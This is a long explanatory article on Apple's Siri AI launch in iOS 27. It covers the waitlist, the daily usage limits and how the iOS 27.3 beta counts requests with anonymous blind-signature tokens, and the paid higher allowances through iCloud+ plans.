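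iGeeksBlog passed on another tip, to switch Siri's language to US English. Users had told of the "Join Waitlist" option appearing after they did this, and of getting access sooner. For someone whose phone was set to an unsupported language, the change would have made them eligible in the first place. It is less clear why it would help someone already using British or Australian English, because iDrop News understood that Apple supported every variety of English from the start.

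Some Mac users avoided the queue. A tester in *Siri waitlist* wrote that deleting one stored setting and restarting the computer turned on Siri AI immediately. If this worked as described, the Mac was enforcing the wait, and Apple's servers responded to a machine that Apple had not yet admitted. iPhone owners cannot edit system settings this way.

### Wait estimates from Apple's servers

Until late August, it was unclear whether the public would also have to join a waitlist. Then pdfu found new waitlist code in the seventh beta of iOS 27 and the matching iPad and Mac betas, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches*. The code allowed a phone to show users their estimated remaining wait after they joined.

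The estimate would come from Apple's servers, because a phone has no data on how many people are ahead or how quickly Apple is admitting them. 9to5Mac describes the estimate as a personalised message, which Apple could change according to demand and capacity. In the invented example, a person with 400,000 people ahead of them would see an estimate of four days. If Apple doubled daily admissions, it could cut the estimate to two days without a software update.

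Apple might not use code that appears in a test version, and eWeek pointed out on 26 August that the company had not confirmed a waitlist for the public release. It also warned against using the beta waits to predict those in September, when far more people would request access. Higher demand would lengthen the wait only if Apple did not raise the admission rate to match, and nobody outside the company knew the planned rate.

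pdfu told worried beta testers that they would not have to join again if they already had Siri AI. In pdfu's view, the waitlist helped Apple manage both the large model downloads and the traffic to its servers, though Apple itself had not given a reason.

The public may never have seen the new estimates. In its guide to the finished version of iOS 27, iGeeksBlog says the "Joined Waiting List" status was the only sign that a request was in the queue. Apple may have left the estimates switched off, or iGeeksBlog may have been describing screens from the earlier betas.

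### The public queue and its end

The waitlist was in place on release day, 14 September, when AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) told readers they would have to join it before Apple gave them access. TechRadar explained the same requirement the next day. On 21 September, Wankhede's *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* (2026), published by Engadget, reported that the waitlist was still slowing the rollout.

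There is much less evidence about how long the public waited than about how long developers did. iGeeksBlog explains how to join and how to recognise the new assistant, but gives no typical waiting time. Vegvari and Danshi Hack, who both looked back on the queue in November, don't give one either. Some testers reported waiting one to two weeks in the summer, but that doesn't show how long the public waited, for the reason eWeek gave.

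Seven weeks after the release, Apple limited the waitlist to times of high demand. Its support page on getting Siri AI had told users that tapping "Try Siri AI (Beta)" would add them to the waitlist, and that the download would start when their wait was over. According to Danshi Hack, the version that Apple published on 2 or 3 November says that the download starts automatically.

AppleInsider tried this on the morning of Friday 6 November and got instant access. That was a single attempt, but the result matches Apple's new wording. The site's headline, *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026), is more accurate than Vegvari's, which says Apple removed the waitlist. Vegvari's article mentions that the waitlist may come back when demand is high.

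The change came about a week after Apple added the five new languages. A large group of people had just become eligible, and Apple evidently did not need a permanent queue for them. It may have waited to see how many would sign up before changing the rule, but it has not explained the timing.

Under the November rule, someone who opted in during December would normally go straight to the download. Apple could still bring back the waitlist, but the reports of the policy change date from 4 to 9 November, so they can't show whether Apple did so in December. Christmas would be an obvious time to restore it, because many people set up new iPhones that day.

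## The daily limits Apple announced without numbers

People who got past the waitlist could use Siri AI, but Apple reserved the right to limit their daily use. In June it mentioned daily limits on some of its AI features, and on 9 September, five days before the release, it named Siri AI as one of those features. It gave no figure either time. Two documents it published on the same day in September also conflict on whether the limits had begun.

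### What Apple disclosed in June

Apple first gave notice of the limits on 8 June, at the very end of a press release about Apple Intelligence. Apple (2026) wrote that some features, "including image generation, have daily usage limits". The press release also introduced Siri AI, but that line did not mention it. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* called image generation the primary example, and a reader could easily have concluded that the limits mainly applied to making pictures.

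Apple (2026) gave developers more detail in a video for its June developer conference. It said other companies' apps could now use a model on Private Cloud Compute, with a daily limit for each user. Apple counts these requests against the user's iCloud account and charges the developer nothing. Requests to the on-device model have no limit. The presenter showed how an app could warn people who were close to their limit and disable the relevant button once they reached it.

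According to *ImageCreator Is Deprecated*, a post on a developer's blog, Apple said in another session that the operating system, by contrast, would manage the limit for Image Playground, so developers would not have to design notices. Apple's developer tools therefore included a system of limits and warnings three months before the public release.

### What Apple added on 9 September

Apple (2026) added Siri AI to its list of features with daily limits in a footnote to a press release about heart-rate sensing and other health features. The footnote also listed the photo-editing tools, Image Playground and the cloud models in Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks. iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) reported the footnote the next day.

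Apple also published a support article on 9 September, and there it listed five groups of features.

| Feature group in the support article | What people use it for | Also in the footnote? |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Conversation, questions and actions in apps | Yes |
| Intelligent photo-editing tools | Removing distractions (Clean Up), adding to the edges of a picture (Extend), shifting its perspective (Spatial Reframing) | Yes |
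| Image Playground | Making pictures from a description | Yes |
| AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Shortcuts | Adding a server model to an automated task | Yes, as "AFM 3 Cloud models" |
| Developers' apps that use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute | Whatever the app offers, such as summarising an article | No |

The last group includes only some developers, because Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* restricts the free server model to members of its small-business programme whose apps have had fewer than two million first-time downloads.

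Apple presented both lists as incomplete. Nazarčuk (2026), in *Apple Intelligence má denní limity*, found more features that may have limits in the Czech version of Apple's setup guide, which marks some features with a note that usage limits may apply. Besides the photo tools and Image Playground, the note appears beside the feature that builds a shortcut from a description and the AI search and captions for home security cameras. Automatic proofreading and Call Context don't have the note. Call Context brings up a booking number when the user phones an airline, and Apple says it runs entirely on the device.

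In the support article, Apple says the limits may vary by feature, request complexity, system demand, "system policies, and other factors". Apple doesn't define "system policies" or specify the "other factors". Because demand is a factor, a user's limit could be lower on a busy day than on a quiet one.

The figures in the article concern home cameras. Video summaries work with one, two or five cameras, depending on the owner's iCloud+ plan.

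### What happens at the limit

According to the September article, a feature that reaches its limit becomes available again after a "time out period". Under Apple's separate usage terms, the feature may become unavailable or lose only some of its functions until the limit resets. Other features keep working in the meantime, so someone who has reached the daily picture limit could still ask Siri AI to find an email.

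It was less clear what would happen to someone who reached the daily limit for Siri AI itself. Read literally, the article meant the whole assistant would stop working, including the timers and short texts that the older Siri had always handled. Apple cleared this up only in November, when it rewrote the article. According to the new version, which Viticci quotes, users will get a notification when they reach the limit, and everyday requests will still work.

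The usage terms also cover "unreasonable use", separately from the daily limit. Apple may slow down or suspend access for people whose use is excessive or automated, judged partly by how much they ask for and how often. It may also change the limits, or the list of features that have them, at any time.

### The conflict over when the limits began

Apple described the limits in several ways between June and November, and its wording is the only official evidence of when they started.

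| Document | Date | How Apple put it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's press release on Apple Intelligence | 8 June | Some features "have" daily limits |
| Footnote in Apple's health press release | 9 September | Features "are subject to" daily limits |
| Apple's support article | 9 September | Apple "will implement" limits "in the future" |
| Apple's usage terms | September | Features "may be subject to" limits |
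| Apple's page for the Apple Watch Series 12 | September | Limits "may apply" |
| Rewritten support article, quoted by Hackett | 16 November | Apple "implements" daily limits |

The footnote also uses the words "in the future", but about paid access, not the limits. Apple may have mistakenly applied the phrase to the limits when it wrote the support article, though it has not said so.

Most of the press believed the support article. 9to5Mac's *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms* noted that Apple had not said when the limits would take effect, as did iClarified. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* reported that there "will be" a daily limit. Eight weeks later, TechRadar's *Apple just confirmed Siri AI will have usage limits* still described the limits as upcoming, although the site had already tested the assistant. AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits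 and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) gave them a start date in its headline.

Apple's text doesn't support that date. In the version that Hackett quotes, increased access starts with iOS 27.3, and Apple describes the ordinary limits in the present tense. Both versions of the article use the phrase "2027 software releases", which almost certainly means iOS 27 and the systems released alongside it, not the calendar year, because Apple used the same phrase in September for software it was about to release. The phrase may have added to the confusion, since Viticci took it to mean that the limits would apply in 2027.

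### Developers who ran into a limit

The best evidence that Apple enforced a daily limit comes from people testing their own apps. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer called vocaro described sending hundreds of short prompts to Private Cloud Compute from a test version of macOS 27 in August. The servers answered 786 requests that day and then refused the rest.

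The rate of requests did not seem to cause the block, since vocaro had sent 501 requests in 15 minutes earlier the same day without trouble. The count also carried over when the program restarted and after a break of almost five hours. Access was still blocked 41 minutes after the first refusal but had returned when vocaro next checked, about 20 hours after that refusal. In a second experiment, the block came at around 1,000 attempts.

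Both blocks happened on test software, but another developer in the thread reported one on a finished release. On 16 October, after about 450 requests from a Mac running macOS 27.0.1, the app received an error meaning the user had reached their quota. Every later request failed that day, but requests worked again the next morning.

The three totals are far apart, as you would expect if the limit depends on demand and the size of each request. An Apple employee in the thread advised against assuming a fixed number, but was referring to temporary rate limits, which Apple uses to control sudden bursts of traffic. Apple's staff also thought vocaro's first block deserved a closer look, because the Mac had reported it as a temporary limit even though it lasted much longer.

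Some refusals aren't caused by a daily limit. *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC* describes a developer's iPhone app that stopped analysing photos after 12 to 20 of them but worked again as soon as it was restarted. A daily limit would have remained in place after the restart, as vocaro's did. An Apple employee guessed that iOS was treating the work as a background task, which it restricts for any model.

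### Whether the limits applied on launch day

Apple may have had limits in force from 14 September but set them so high that hardly anyone noticed. The present tense in the June press release and the September footnote supports this. The phrase "in the future" in the support article is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because Apple published the article five days before the release, when a limit due to start on launch day was still in the future.

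The article more naturally means that Apple had not yet switched the limits on. That would explain why ordinary users don't seem to have reported running out of Siri AI requests between the launch and mid-November. It fits less well with the block on 16 October. Apple could have been restricting the developer for unreasonable use, and hundreds of test requests in a day might well qualify. But the developer got the error Apple provides for a used-up daily quota, and access came back by the next morning, as it would if a daily limit had reset.

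Apple may also have applied daily limits to some features first and left others for later. It had a good reason to begin with developers' apps, because an app with a faulty loop can send hundreds of requests in minutes, which a person talking to Siri cannot do. The usage terms allow this approach, but it fits poorly with the footnote, where Apple named Siri AI and left out developers' apps, the only group in which anyone is known to have hit a daily quota.

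The October report is good evidence that Apple was enforcing a quota on developers' apps a month after the launch. Whether it was also enforcing one on Siri AI remains unclear, because people who never reach a high limit can't tell that it exists. If Siri AI had stopped at 450 requests, the October developer's total, a user would have had to make a request about every two minutes for 16 hours to reach the limit. If Apple counted each contact with its servers and every question needed two, the user would still have had to ask a question about every four minutes.

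Apple seems somewhat more likely to have set a high limit from the start than to have set none. It had a working quota system before the release, and by 16 November, while iOS 27.3 was still in testing, it was describing the limits as current. In practice the difference was small for most people, who were unlikely to reach the limit mentioned in the fine print.

### What Apple left out

Apple did not say what counted toward the daily limits. In the June video it spoke of requests, but that was about developers' apps. It also did not explain whether a complex request would use more of the allowance than a simple one. The search for a nearby bookshop that contacted the servers twice could have counted as one request or two.

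Apple also didn't say when the limit resets. "Daily" suggests a new allowance each day, perhaps at midnight, while "time out period" sounds more like a countdown that starts when the user reaches the limit. Someone who ran out at 10 p.m. would wait two hours under a midnight reset, but until 10 p.m. the next day under a 24-hour countdown. In Vocaro's August test, access returned in under 20 hours, which is evidence against a 24-hour countdown, at least for apps on the test software. Vocaro suspected a rolling window, in which old requests stop counting after a certain number of hours, but could not measure its length.

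Apple's developer tools have a field for the reset date, but it was empty in both developers' reports, even during the blocks. The tools were also supposed to show when a user was approaching the limit. vocaro checked the status 1,517 times in one day and it never changed from "below limit", so an app that relied on it could not have warned anyone.

In September, Apple promised more access for a fee but still gave no price. It also didn't say how many requests users would get, not even a typical figure or a guaranteed minimum. The first figures came from outside the company in late November, when *Siri AI usage limits reportedly start at 20 tokens a day* (Chawake, 2026) reported on allowances in the iOS 27.3 beta.

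## How the iOS 27.3 beta counts requests

Apple released the second beta of iOS 27.3 on 16 November 2026, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026), and rewrote its support article on usage limits at the same time. The new text explained which Siri requests the limit affects but still gave no number. Ten days later pdfu, who had found the waitlist code in August, published figures from the beta. According to those figures, each device gets 20 access tokens a day for Siri AI. A single question can use two or three. In early December several sites reported that the earlier limit had been 320.

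### Everyday and advanced requests

Apple divides Siri requests into everyday and advanced ones, and limits only the advanced ones. Asking Siri to text Mark about Annika's party is an everyday request if the user supplies the address, and an advanced one if Siri has to look it up.

Apple's other advanced example, which Viticci also quotes, is "Add a summary of my San Francisco trip note to this email draft." Siri has to find the note, summarize it and put the summary in the draft. If the user dictated the words to add, the request would be much more like the text message that already included the address. Hackett says creating a calendar event also counts as an everyday task.

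In these examples, the category depends on how much Siri has to work out for itself. But the examples are all clear-cut, and Apple does not say how it would classify questions the older Siri could already answer using the internet, such as tomorrow's weather or the height of a mountain. Apple promises to notify users when they reach the limit, but it doesn't mention any label that would identify an advanced request beforehand.

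After that notification, only everyday requests work until the limit resets or the user upgrades to an eligible iCloud+ plan. *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy* (Marteklas, 2026) describes a bigger change, in which the old Siri replaces the new one and handles simple commands on the device. Apple does not say which version answers. The difference would matter to someone in the middle of a long conversation, because the older Siri probably could not continue it.

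### How a phone gets its tokens

Each token in the beta is a single-use pass for one call to Private Cloud Compute. IT之家 warned its readers that these differ from a language model's tokens, which are fragments of text. Twenty of those would make about one sentence.

The phone gets these passes, or tokens, from Apple's Token Granting Service. The service identifies the user and checks that they are eligible and have allowance left, but it does not receive the question. If the check succeeds, the service sends the phone a batch of tokens to store, usually five for a feature with a limit. The phone uses one token for each call and requests more as needed.

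With an allowance of 20, the phone can collect four batches of five tokens in a day. Once it has used them and the service refuses a fifth batch, it can't make any more calls for that feature. The servers that answer questions therefore only need to check that each call comes with a valid token, without keeping a tally for each person.

This also fits what happened to vocaro, the developer who reached a limit while testing an app in August. Restarting the program did not reset the count, which is what you would expect if Apple was keeping the count on its own servers.

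### How a limit can work without identifying the user

The arrangement resembles a fairground where visitors buy tickets at a booth and hand them over at the rides. The booth attendant can see who is buying, while the ride operator only checks that the ticket is genuine. But if the tickets have serial numbers and the booth records who bought each one, anyone with the records from both the booth and the rides can work out who went on which ride. Apple runs the granting service and controls the software on the answering servers, so separating the two jobs would not be enough to protect users.

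A blind signature solves this problem by letting a service approve a serial number without seeing it. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in the early 1980s. When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it said the system used single-use credentials based on RSA blind signatures. pdfu describes a token in the beta that proves the user has some allowance left without revealing who they are, which is consistent with that design.

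The example below uses tiny numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The service signs a number by raising it to the seventh power. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

| Step | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The phone picks a serial number | None | 4 |
| The phone disguises it with a secret number, 8 | 4 × 8³ = 2,048 | 2 |
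| The granting service signs the disguised number | 2⁷ = 128 | 29 |
| The phone removes the disguise | 16 × 8 = 128, which leaves 29, so the signature is 16 | 16 |
| The answering server checks the signature | 16³ = 4,096 | 4 |

The granting service handles only the numbers 2 and 29. The answering server later receives 4 and 16, a valid pair that doesn't appear in the granting service's records. Even someone with both sets of records could not match them by number, because a different secret would have disguised a different serial number as 2. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, since anyone could work out the signing power from a number as small as 33. They also need a record of spent serial numbers, or a user could copy a token and spend it twice.

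A blind signature doesn't hide the phone's network address or the time of a request. Apple said in 2024 that an outside company's relay would remove the address before the request reached Private Cloud Compute. Issuing tokens in batches should make requests harder to match by time. If a phone fetched one token immediately before each request, someone with logs from both the granting service and Private Cloud Compute could often match the entries. With a batch of five, the phone can make several requests without contacting the granting service, although the first request after a refill may still be easier to match than the rest.

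The granting service still gives Apple some information about a person's habits. Apple can estimate roughly how much someone uses a feature from how often their phone asks for more tokens. Because Siri and image tools have separate allowances in the beta, Apple can presumably also see which feature each batch is for. This information is much less revealing than the questions themselves.

### What the daily allowances cover

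According to pdfu, each device gets 20 tokens a day for Siri AI and 10 for Image Playground and generative photo editing. The cloud models in Shortcuts get 5, and so do other developers' apps that use Apple's server models. *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) gives the same base figure for Siri AI but also credits pdfu, so it is not independent confirmation.

The number of questions these tokens cover depends on how many calls Siri makes to the servers for each one. Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) explains that Siri may make separate calls to plan a task, run a tool and answer. pdfu's search for an open bookshop took two calls, so it used two tokens. More complex tasks can use up to three.

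| Tokens per request | Requests from 20 tokens | Tokens left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2, such as the bookshop search | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |

Four requests that use two tokens each and four that use three each would use up the whole allowance. Users can't see in advance how many tokens a request will use, but they should be able to check afterwards in the Apple Intelligence Report how many calls it needed.

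Marteklas reports that opening a new conversation with Siri in the beta uses at least one token, even if the user never asks anything. Opening the assistant by accident five times would use up at least a quarter of the day's allowance. Marteklas hopes this is a bug, and it would be odd for Apple to keep it in a finished system that is supposed to count server work.

The allowances for Shortcuts and other apps are much smaller. A shortcut that runs every hour and makes one call each time would stop working properly after five hours. The developer who reached a quota in October had made about 450 requests that day from one Mac. With an allowance of five, the same app would fail on its sixth request. Apple treats these apps as a single category, which suggests that all the apps on a device share the five tokens, although this isn't clear from the reports.

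Tokens also stay on the device that requested them. Someone with an iPhone and a Mac would have 20 on each for Siri AI. If the phone ran out, they could not use the Mac's tokens on it, but they could still ask their question on the Mac. People on larger iCloud+ plans get extra tokens to share, but each device uses up its own allowance first.

### Regional differences and the planned refund

Gizchina reports that pdfu found these separate allowances active in only 16 regions, including the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Mexico. In other places, such as the UK, devices take batches of tokens from a general pool. Neither account gives the size of that pool, so a British user can't assume they have 20 tokens for Siri AI. If all the features share the pool, making pictures could leave fewer tokens for Siri.

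The UK is also one of the places where Apple does not sell higher limits for Siri AI. iMore's *I'd be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) lists the others as Brazil, the EU and South Korea. AppleInsider's *Sunday Reboot* (2026) found no clear reason for leaving out the UK. Apple may have introduced separate allowances only where it plans to sell increases, because it needs a base figure to multiply. The UK fits this explanation, but the reports don't specify which system the other excluded places use.

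Apple also plans to refund some of the token usage for simple requests, according to IT之家's account of pdfu's findings. Each call currently uses one token, however little work it involves. The new system would match token usage more closely to the work each request requires, but Apple had not switched it on in the second beta.

As an invented example, suppose Apple refunded one of the two tokens for a bookshop search. A person with 20 tokens could then make 19 searches instead of 10. Each search would reduce the balance by one, but the phone would still require two tokens to start a search, so the person could not make a twentieth with the one token left.

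A refund is harder to design than a charge. The answering server can measure how much work a request took but should not be able to identify the user, while the granting service can identify the user but has no record of the question. The answering server could send the phone a new anonymous token, or a credit that the phone could exchange for one. IT之家 does not say which method Apple plans to use.

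### From 320 to 20

On 1 December, several sites reported that Apple was cutting the daily limit for Siri AI from 320 to 20, a fall of 93.75 percent. AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) rounded this to 93 percent, and a day later Chawake (2026) rounded it to 94 percent in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*.

The reports seem to depend on very few original sources, perhaps only one, so the number of articles is not a good guide to the strength of the evidence. Marteklas attributes the numbers to a Reddit user who read the system logs in the second beta of macOS 27.3, the matching Mac update. iMore credits a recap by pdfu. *Siri AI's Daily Limit Falls From 320 to 20* (Kowalski, 2026) attributes the figures to one developer's reading of the beta. The Reddit user may be pdfu, or one of them may have repeated the other's findings.

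Marteklas gives the fullest comparison with macOS 27.2. The percentages below assume that the old and new figures count the same thing.

| Feature | Reported daily limit per device in 27.2 | Reported daily limit per device in 27.3 beta 2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 320 | 20 | 93.75% |
| Image Playground and photo editing | 120 | 10 | 91.7% |
| Cloud models in Shortcuts | 140 | 5 | 96.4% |

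It is not certain that the old and new figures count the same thing. Marteklas calls the old figure "requests" and the new one "units", and explains that a complex request can use two or more units. Chawake and iMore call both figures requests, while Kowalski calls both tokens. "Request" can mean either a user's question or one of the calls the phone makes to answer it.

If both figures count calls, the old limit covered 160 bookshop searches and the new one covers 10, a fall of 93.75 percent. If the old figure counted whole questions instead, the fall is from 320 searches to 10, or 96.9 percent. The old figure seems more likely to have counted calls, since the system would have to count them anyway to spend the tokens, but none of the reports includes a test that would settle it.

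Apple is reducing the limits for most plans, but not for every user. AppleInsider says the reduction is "across the board", even for people who pay, but by the figures in Marteklas's article, someone with the 12 TB plan and a single device would have 400 tokens a day, more than the old 320 if both figures count calls. A subscriber on the 2 TB plan would have 100.

If the reading of the logs is right, Apple already limited Siri AI to 320 calls in the release version of iOS 27.2, which came out in October. That limit would allow a call every three minutes for 16 hours, which may explain why hardly anyone noticed it. iMore quotes one Reddit user who had not known there was a limit. However, a number in a log is weaker evidence than a refused request, and nobody in these reports describes reaching 320.

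Apple has not confirmed the 320, the 20 or any of the other base allowances. It has confirmed that the limits are daily, that each device has its own, and that everyday requests still work after the user reaches the Siri AI limit. The only figures it has given for the size of that limit are the multiples for paid plans. It has also called the limit "generous", which would have been fair for 320 but is hard to apply to 20 when an ordinary search for a shop uses two.

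### Macworld's test and the release of iOS 27.3

According to Gizchina, Mahmoud Itani of Macworld reached the limit after a few fairly light tasks, despite having the 2 TB plan. Itani was presumably using the beta, because that plan raises the limit only starting with iOS 27.3.

The result is hard to reconcile with pdfu's figures. The 2 TB plan should give one device up to 100 tokens a day, enough for 50 bookshop searches or 33 requests that use three tokens each. If Itani made ten requests, each would have had to use ten tokens.

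Sharing could explain part of the difference. Of those 100 tokens, 80 come from a pool that the subscriber's other devices and participating family members can also use. If they had already used up the pool, Itani's device would have had only its own 20 tokens, which could easily run out after a few tasks. Opening a conversation also uses tokens, so they would run out even sooner. Apple also allows the limits to vary with demand, so the allowance on the day of the test may have been lower than the one pdfu found.

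iTouch.hu's *Meglepően szigorú Siri AI napi használati korlátok* (2026) tells a similar story in the first person. The writer, also on the 2 TB plan, says that simple commands such as sending a message or asking about the weather were enough to reach the limit. The account is so close to Itani's that it may be a retelling, and it's safer not to count it as a second case. It also conflicts with Apple's rule that simple texts don't count, and it mentions using Siri AI on an Apple TV, which is not in Apple's compatibility list.

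Itani's test is therefore good evidence that a paying user could run out of tokens on the beta without trying very hard. It's much weaker evidence about how long 100 tokens would last, because the number of tokens Itani had that day is unknown.

iOS 27.3 was still in beta on 2 December, when iMore described the reported allowances as beta findings that Apple had not verified. Gizchina expected the finished version later that month. The allowance of 20 could change before then, and perhaps afterwards without another update, since the granting service checks each user's balance on Apple's side.

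## Paying for more use through iCloud+

From iOS 27.3, people who use up their advanced requests can wait for the limit to reset or move to a larger iCloud+ plan. Apple had linked extra AI use to its storage subscription since June, but it did not publish which plans were eligible or how large the increases were until 16 November.

### From "most plans" to a table

In June, Apple promised increased access with "most" iCloud+ plans, without naming the exceptions. MacRumors thought Apple would probably leave out the cheapest plan, which costs $0.99 a month in the US.

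iCloud+ already included more than storage. Hide My Email, for example, lets people sign up for things without giving their real email address. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* described the iOS 27 version as more like an AI plan that happens to include storage. Amit Daryanani, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, called the limits a potential "monetization lever" and suggested that Apple could later add more AI features to iCloud+ or Apple One, its subscription bundle.

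Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the idea on the company's quarterly results call with analysts on 30 July. Snell (2026), in *One last time, this is Tim*, published the full transcript. Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked how use of the public beta was affecting Apple's thinking about computing costs and about recovering some of them through iCloud+. Cook praised the early feedback on Siri AI, then said it was too early to claim "a complete plan for that". He said some people would want to use it a lot, so Apple would have "some kind of upgrade possibilities on iCloud Plus" and would see how many took them up.

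The remark about a complete plan came in response to Ng's question about computing costs, and Cook was more definite about the upgrades than about the costs. Without that context, the remark could suggest that Apple had not decided whether to sell upgrades.

Later in the call, Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked whether Siri AI would force Apple to spend more on equipment. Cook said Apple used both its own data centres and other companies', and that its AI spending had already grown. The effect of Siri AI on costs was still unknown, but heavy users could move to a larger iCloud plan. Cook called the balance between those costs and upgrades "a bit uncertain at the moment".

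Cook therefore confirmed that Apple would offer heavy users an upgrade through iCloud+. Both answers were about Siri AI, which Apple had not named in June among the features with daily limits. Cook did not give a price, a date, the eligible plans or the size of any increase. He also did not say outright that Siri AI would have a daily limit, though Apple would have had little extra use to sell without one.

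Bloomberg's Mark Gurman responded that the plan "isn't new" and dated from the June conference, according to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27*. He added that 2 TB plans had higher limits for Siri AI, which Apple had not announced. Apple's November table confirmed the higher limits but also included an increase for the much cheaper 200 GB plan.

This was Cook's final earnings call, and *Tim Cook's last quarter as Apple CEO* (Ortutay, 2026) covered the results as the end of his time in the job. John Ternus was chief executive when Siri AI came out on 14 September. In October, MacRumors reported that Cook had stepped down before the launch of the iPhone Duo, which Apple introduced at its 9 September event.

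Apple's wording that day was less specific than Cook's. Apple promised expanded access "for a fee in the future" in a footnote quoted in MacTech's *There will be a daily usage limit for Siri AI* (2026), and wrote in a support article published the same day that increased access would be available "for a fee". Neither statement mentioned iCloud+, so readers who had missed the June announcement might have expected a separate AI subscription. MacTech noted that Apple had not explained how much or how it would charge, but mentioned the earlier promise about iCloud+.

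The November version of the article specified that Apple offered increased access through "eligible iCloud+ plans". Gizchina noted that Apple had not announced any plan sold only for Siri AI.

### What each plan adds

Hackett reproduced Apple's table of plans, and Velasco (2026) matched the increases to US prices in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*. The token column below, which is not Apple's, shows the daily tokens for a subscriber with one device, calculated by applying Apple's multiples to pdfu's reported base of 20 tokens a day.

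| iCloud+ plan | US price per month | Apple's daily limit for Siri AI | Tokens a day on one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paid plan | $0 | Standard | 20 |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard | 20 |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times standard | Up to 40 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times standard | Up to 100 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times standard | Up to 200 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times standard | Up to 400 |

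The multiples include the free allowance, so a plan with twice the standard limit adds 20 tokens, not 40, and the 2 TB plan adds 80.

Subscribers to the 50 GB plan have the same AI limits as people who pay nothing, which may be why IT之家's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026) lists the plan as free. IT之家 also reports that Apple is leaving plan prices unchanged for now and offers no further increase above 12 TB. People who already pay for 200 GB or more will therefore get a higher limit at no extra cost, at least where Apple offers the increase.

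Hackett called Apple's table a "Bezos chart", a joke about the graphs without numbers that Amazon showed under its founder, Jeff Bezos. Customers can see that the 12 TB plan allows four times as much use as the 2 TB plan, but Apple doesn't give enough information to tell whether either plan would cover a day's work.

The same multiples apply to other features with daily limits. According to IT之家, a 2 TB subscriber gets 50 tokens a day instead of 10 for Image Playground and photo editing, 25 instead of 5 for cloud models in Shortcuts, and a separate 25 instead of 5 for other developers' apps.

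Shortcuts users need an iCloud+ plan of at least 200 GB to choose AFM Cloud Pro, Apple's most capable server model. The 200 GB plan provides basic access, and the larger plans provide up to 5, 10 or 20 times as much. For this one use, Apple is charging for a feature as well as a higher limit.

Subscribers in the UK and other places where Apple does not offer the increase for Siri AI can buy the 2 TB plan but get no extra Siri AI requests with it. Apple gave no reason for these exclusions, according to AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026). iMore describes the exclusion as applying only to Siri AI, so the plan may still raise the limits for image tools there. Gizchina mentions Canada as another exception because the cheapest paid plan there brings no extra access, but the 50 GB plan brings none in the US either.

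### One shared increase, not one for each device

Apple's table lists every increase as a multiple of the "Standard Device Limit", so a subscriber with an iPhone and a Mac could reasonably expect a 2 TB plan to give each device five times that limit.

Under Apple's rules, as iMore summarises them, each device has its own free allowance, but the subscriber's devices and participating family members share the additional access from iCloud+. Apple uses the device limit only to measure the size of that shared increase. With a device limit of 20 tokens, the 2 TB plan adds one pool of 80 tokens, however many devices draw on it.

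| Devices on a 2 TB plan | Total if each device had 5 times the limit | Total with one shared increase |
|---|---|---|
| One iPhone | 100 | 100 |
| An iPhone and a Mac | 200 | 120 |
| Four iPhones in a family | 400 | 160 |

Each device uses up its free allowance before it draws on the shared pool. Suppose the owner of the iPhone and the Mac makes 30 bookshop searches on the phone, at two tokens each. The first 20 tokens come from the phone's allowance and the other 40 from the pool. That leaves the Mac's own 20 tokens and another 40 in the pool, enough for 30 more searches on the Mac.

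This order benefits the subscriber. If devices drew on the shared pool first, one person could empty it in the morning while the free allowances on several devices went unused. Small amounts may still be wasted, because a phone that collected a batch of five tokens from the pool and used one would presumably keep the other four, even if the Mac had run out.

IT之家 describes three pools in the beta, one each for the device, the account and the family. The account pool presumably serves people who subscribe alone, while relatives who share subscriptions through Apple's Family Sharing draw on the family pool.

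Family members use the extra allowance on a first-come, first-served basis, according to IT之家. In the family with four iPhones, one person could use all 80 shared tokens, leaving the others with only their free 20 each. If they divided the pool equally, each would have 40 tokens a day, the same as one person on the 200 GB plan. A device reaches Apple's "up to 5 times" only if it gets the whole pool, so a family can't expect that multiple for everyone.

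### When the allowance resets

In September, Apple mentioned only a "time out period". *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited* (Khan, 2026) reports the more detailed rules from November. Limits reset around midnight in the user's time zone, and unused allowance does not carry over.

Gizchina reports that the allowance resets at midnight local time, which is accurate for most people at home. For travellers, it resets at midnight in the time zone of their Apple Account's region. Someone from Tokyo visiting New York in December would get the new allowance at 10 a.m., when it is midnight in Japan. The rule is less clear for accounts in countries with several time zones, such as the US.

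A Family Sharing group's daily pool resets at midnight in the time zone of the person who bought the plan. If a parent in Los Angeles pays for it, a student in New York has to wait until 3 a.m. for the reset. Separate resets for each time zone would make a shared pool hard to manage.

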